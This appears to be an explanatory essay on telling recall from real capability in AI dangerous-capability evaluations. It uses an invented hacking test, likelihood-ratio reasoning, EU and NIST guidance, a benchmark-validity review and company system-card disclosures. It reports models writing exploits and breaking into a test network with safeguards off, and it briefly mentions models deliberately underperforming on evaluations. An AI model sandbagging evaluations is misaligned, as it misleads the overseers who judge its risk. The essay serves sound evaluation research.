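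The model has no refusal training and works offline, with frozen copies of the software it needs. The evaluators later repeat the original tasks with web access.

| | Originals | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Model, offline | 48 of 60 (80%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Specialists, offline | 66 of 120 (55%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Model, with web access | 53 of 60 (88%) | – |

The model's score drops by 10 points and the specialists' by 5, so the excess drop is 5 points. The model solved eight flaws only in the original and two only in the variant, which gives the excess a standard error of about 8 points and a 95% interval from −11 to 21. That interval is too wide to show much about how far recall inflated the original score. The model's 70% score on the variants is more useful, because its interval, from 58% to 82%, is comfortably above the claim's 50%.

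In three of its 18 failures on variants, the model submitted the published attack, including numbers that fit only the original program, so it had evidently remembered those three attacks.

The company then searches its training data and finds a published attack for 21 of the 60 flaws.

| | Originals | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Published attack found (21 flaws) | 19 (90%) | 16 (76%) |
| None found (39 flaws) | 29 (74%) | 26 (67%) |

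The drop is larger for the exposed flaws, as we would expect if the model were recalling published attacks, but 21 flaws are too few to be sure. The model also did better on variants of the exposed flaws than on variants of the others, even though the published attacks didn't work on them. This may be because people prefer to write about easy flaws, or because the model learned something from the published attacks that it could adapt.

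Sorting the flaws by technique affects the interpretation of the results more than anything else. The model solved 38 of the 44 variants that a standard technique works on (86%), but only four of the other 16 (25%). The professional specialists' success rate also fell, from 59% to 25%, so the unusual flaws are hard, and the model did as well on them as the specialists did. Without the specialists' results, the evaluators might conclude that the model can use only the standard technique.

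With web access, the model opened a published attack in 11 of its 53 successes. Those 11 are weak evidence of its own ability, but a real attacker would also have the web, so the 88% success rate is the better guide to what the model could do with known flaws.

The company's report could then conclude:

> The model wrote working attacks for 70% of 60 altered programs (95% interval 58–82%) while offline and without refusal training. Recall of published attacks cannot explain most of these successes. The result applies to small, undefended programs with one known flaw. We did not test whether the model can find unknown flaws or break into a defended network.

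The invented company would need a different test for the last of these, and a real test shows how hard it is to word the conclusion. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which the designers deliberately planted no way in, so there was no intended solution to leak. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. One attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

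Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on that network. They imply much less about other networks, because all 12 attempts were on the same one. According to Thesis9, nobody was defending the network, the testers had turned off the model's hacking safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions limit how far the result extends to real companies, but they don't make it more likely that the model relied on recall.

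### Adding up the evidence

Likelihood ratios give a way to combine several imperfect checks. A likelihood ratio compares how probable a result is under two explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the model generalized) / P(result if the model retrieved)

For the 39 invented flaws for which the search found no published attack, the evaluators might start with even odds between generalization and retrieval. They might estimate that a score would hold on variants 80% of the time if the model generalized and 20% of the time if it retrieved. The score held fairly well, so the odds in favor of generalization would become 0.8/0.2 = 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

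A clean exposure check is much weaker evidence because searches miss so much. If it occurs 90% of the time under generalization and 60% under retrieval, it multiplies the odds of generalization by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. Together, the two results give odds of 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

The evaluators would have learned more from a positive exposure check than from a negative one. On the same assumptions, a positive result occurs 10% of the time under generalization and 40% under retrieval, so it divides the odds of generalization by 4.

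The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A skeptic who starts at 1 to 9 ends up at 6 to 9, or a 40% probability, after seeing the same two results.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the checks are independent under each explanation, and often they aren't. Suppose the model trained on reworded versions of the attacks. That training would make both checks look reassuring. The search would miss the reworded versions because the words differ, and the model would pass the variants because it had already seen many variations.

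The second ratio should therefore describe models that have already passed the variants. If 85% of the retrieving models that pass also have a clean check, the ratio is 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and the final figure is 81% instead of 86%. Counting two similar sets of variants as a factor of 4 each is a worse mistake. It gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, even though a template that still works when variables are renamed would probably also work when code is rearranged.

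The same problem arises when evaluators use a second benchmark to support a result. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that separate measures of one ability should share a signal distinct from each measure's own errors. Two hacking tests built from the same public vulnerabilities also share their contamination, so their agreement is weaker evidence of hacking ability than it seems.

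Leaving out an explanation can also mislead evaluators. Suppose they start with 40% for generalization, 40% for retrieval and 20% for a shortcut, and a shortcut is as likely as generalization to produce the two reassuring results. After both checks, the probability of generalization is only 60%. A counterbalanced test can recover much of the lost confidence. If the model passes it, and a pass is 90% likely under generalization or retrieval but 10% likely under a shortcut, the probability of generalization rises to 82%.

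All of these percentages are guesses. Evaluators could improve them by running the checks on models they have trained with and without the test material, though such models are usually small. The calculation also treats retrieval and generalization as alternatives for the whole test, when a model may well have recalled three answers and worked out the rest. It is still worth doing, because evaluators have to estimate how often each check would miss retrieval that had occurred.

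### What the EU requires and what NIST advises

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed official expectations. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary tool for meeting the AI Act's requirements. Companies may show compliance in other ways. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission.

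Companies that sign the safety chapter (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself, external validity means it is a fair guide to what happens outside the test, and reproducibility means others can get the same result.

The Code's examples of how to show internal validity include several of the checks in the table. Companies can control for confounding variables, reduce spurious correlations, respect canary strings, keep test data out of training, and inspect what the model did in detail. They can also rerun an evaluation after changing things like the strength of the prompt, which they could do without writing a matched variant. A company can meet the commitment without using all of these checks.

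The Code has stricter requirements for preventing misleadingly low scores. Signatories must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the relevant attackers could, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, evaluation teams should get the model's raw outputs, information about relevant training data, and a version with the fewest safeguards. With that access, an outside team could run most of the historical checks.

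They would also need time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, though it doesn't set this as a minimum. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, a span of 15 weekdays. It had the updated launch candidates for only the last six. It still found a serious gap in the model's refusals, but a team that also had to write variants and test experts on them would struggle to finish in three weeks.

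In the United States, the guidance is voluntary. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. A companion NIST publication uses statistical models to estimate how hard each question is and how accurate an AI model would be on questions beyond those in a benchmark. These statistical models could help the invented company tell whether low scores on variants come from harder questions or poor transfer.

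In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside evaluators. It warns that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, can raise scores. It recommends private questions or answers, varied items, manual inspection of the items, and statistically sound human baselines. It doesn't cover agent tests, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results, so someone running a hacking evaluation would need other sources for much of their guidance.

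NIST has also started a program that tests models on data they can't have seen. The program will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### How 445 benchmarks measured up

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) shows how far ordinary practice falls short of this advice. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model and then human reviewers removed those that didn't introduce a relevant benchmark. A team of 29 experts reviewed the remaining 445.

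| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The missing statistics are probably the most damaging gap for the methods described here. A drop in scores on variants means little without an error margin, as the invented evaluation shows, and most of the benchmarks also had no human baseline to compare it with.

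Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers prepare for contamination by building in tests for it, holding back some items, and checking whether the source material is already in common training data. They also point out that a benchmark can lose its value without any leak, because developers gradually select the techniques that do well on it.

The percentages are less certain than their decimal places imply. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement that low makes differences of a few percentage points unreliable, but the finding that statistical tests were rare still holds. A bigger limitation is that the sample excludes benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. These include many dangerous-capability tests, which could be better or worse than the benchmarks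 sampled.

### What the companies disclose

Developers report their evaluations in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. To tell whether a dangerous-capability score reflects recall, a reader would need the dates of the test items, the cutoff date for each source of training data, the share of items found in the training data, and the score on variants of those items.

OpenAI disclosed some of this for Astra. The name of the hacking test it built to follow ExploitBench shows that the flaws date from June to August 2026, and OpenAI also said which version of the model it tested. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog, reports that the model's score fell from 100% to 39% between the two tests.

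A fall that large suggests that Astra had memorized most of the older attacks, but it isn't enough to establish this. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes the newer results in terms of running arbitrary code, which is the most demanding level of the original test. The fall in GPT-5.6 Sol's score between the same two tests, measured in the same way, would show how much of Astra's fall was due to difficulty. Whatever caused the fall, a score of 39% on recent, serious flaws in a major browser's engine is alarming.

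OpenAI has been more explicit about its alignment tests, which examine how a model behaves rather than what it can do. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it added a note clarifying which of these tests it had built after training the model. A similar note for each dangerous-capability test would take a line or two. Such notes would matter most for the tests that inform OpenAI's decisions about risk levels, which its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates from those it includes for information.

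Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on decontamination in the chapter on general capabilities, but none by that name in the chapter on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic took another precaution there by counting the best score from any version of the model saved during training, including versions without safeguards. This exaggerates ability a little, but overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it.

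The card also reports that on AI research tests, Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores above which Anthropic could no longer rule out its next risk level. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions of the model and a survey of its staff. Contamination checks can't make a test informative again once a model has passed it through real capability rather than memorized answers.

Anthropic's more recent card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses expert judgment to assess novelty. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which people worked with the model on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out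 of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work.

That last observation bears directly on retrieval, and a contamination check would have missed it. The experts could make it because they knew the literature well enough to recognize an old idea in slightly different form. Their estimates of time saved are weaker evidence, because nobody tested them by doing the same work without the model.

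Companies have a good reason to keep dangerous test items secret, since publishing them would contaminate the next evaluation and might help an attacker. That reason doesn't apply to the share of items found in the training data or to the score on variants. The EU's Code doesn't guarantee that these figures become public. It requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for the EU's AI Office, but they need only publish a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.
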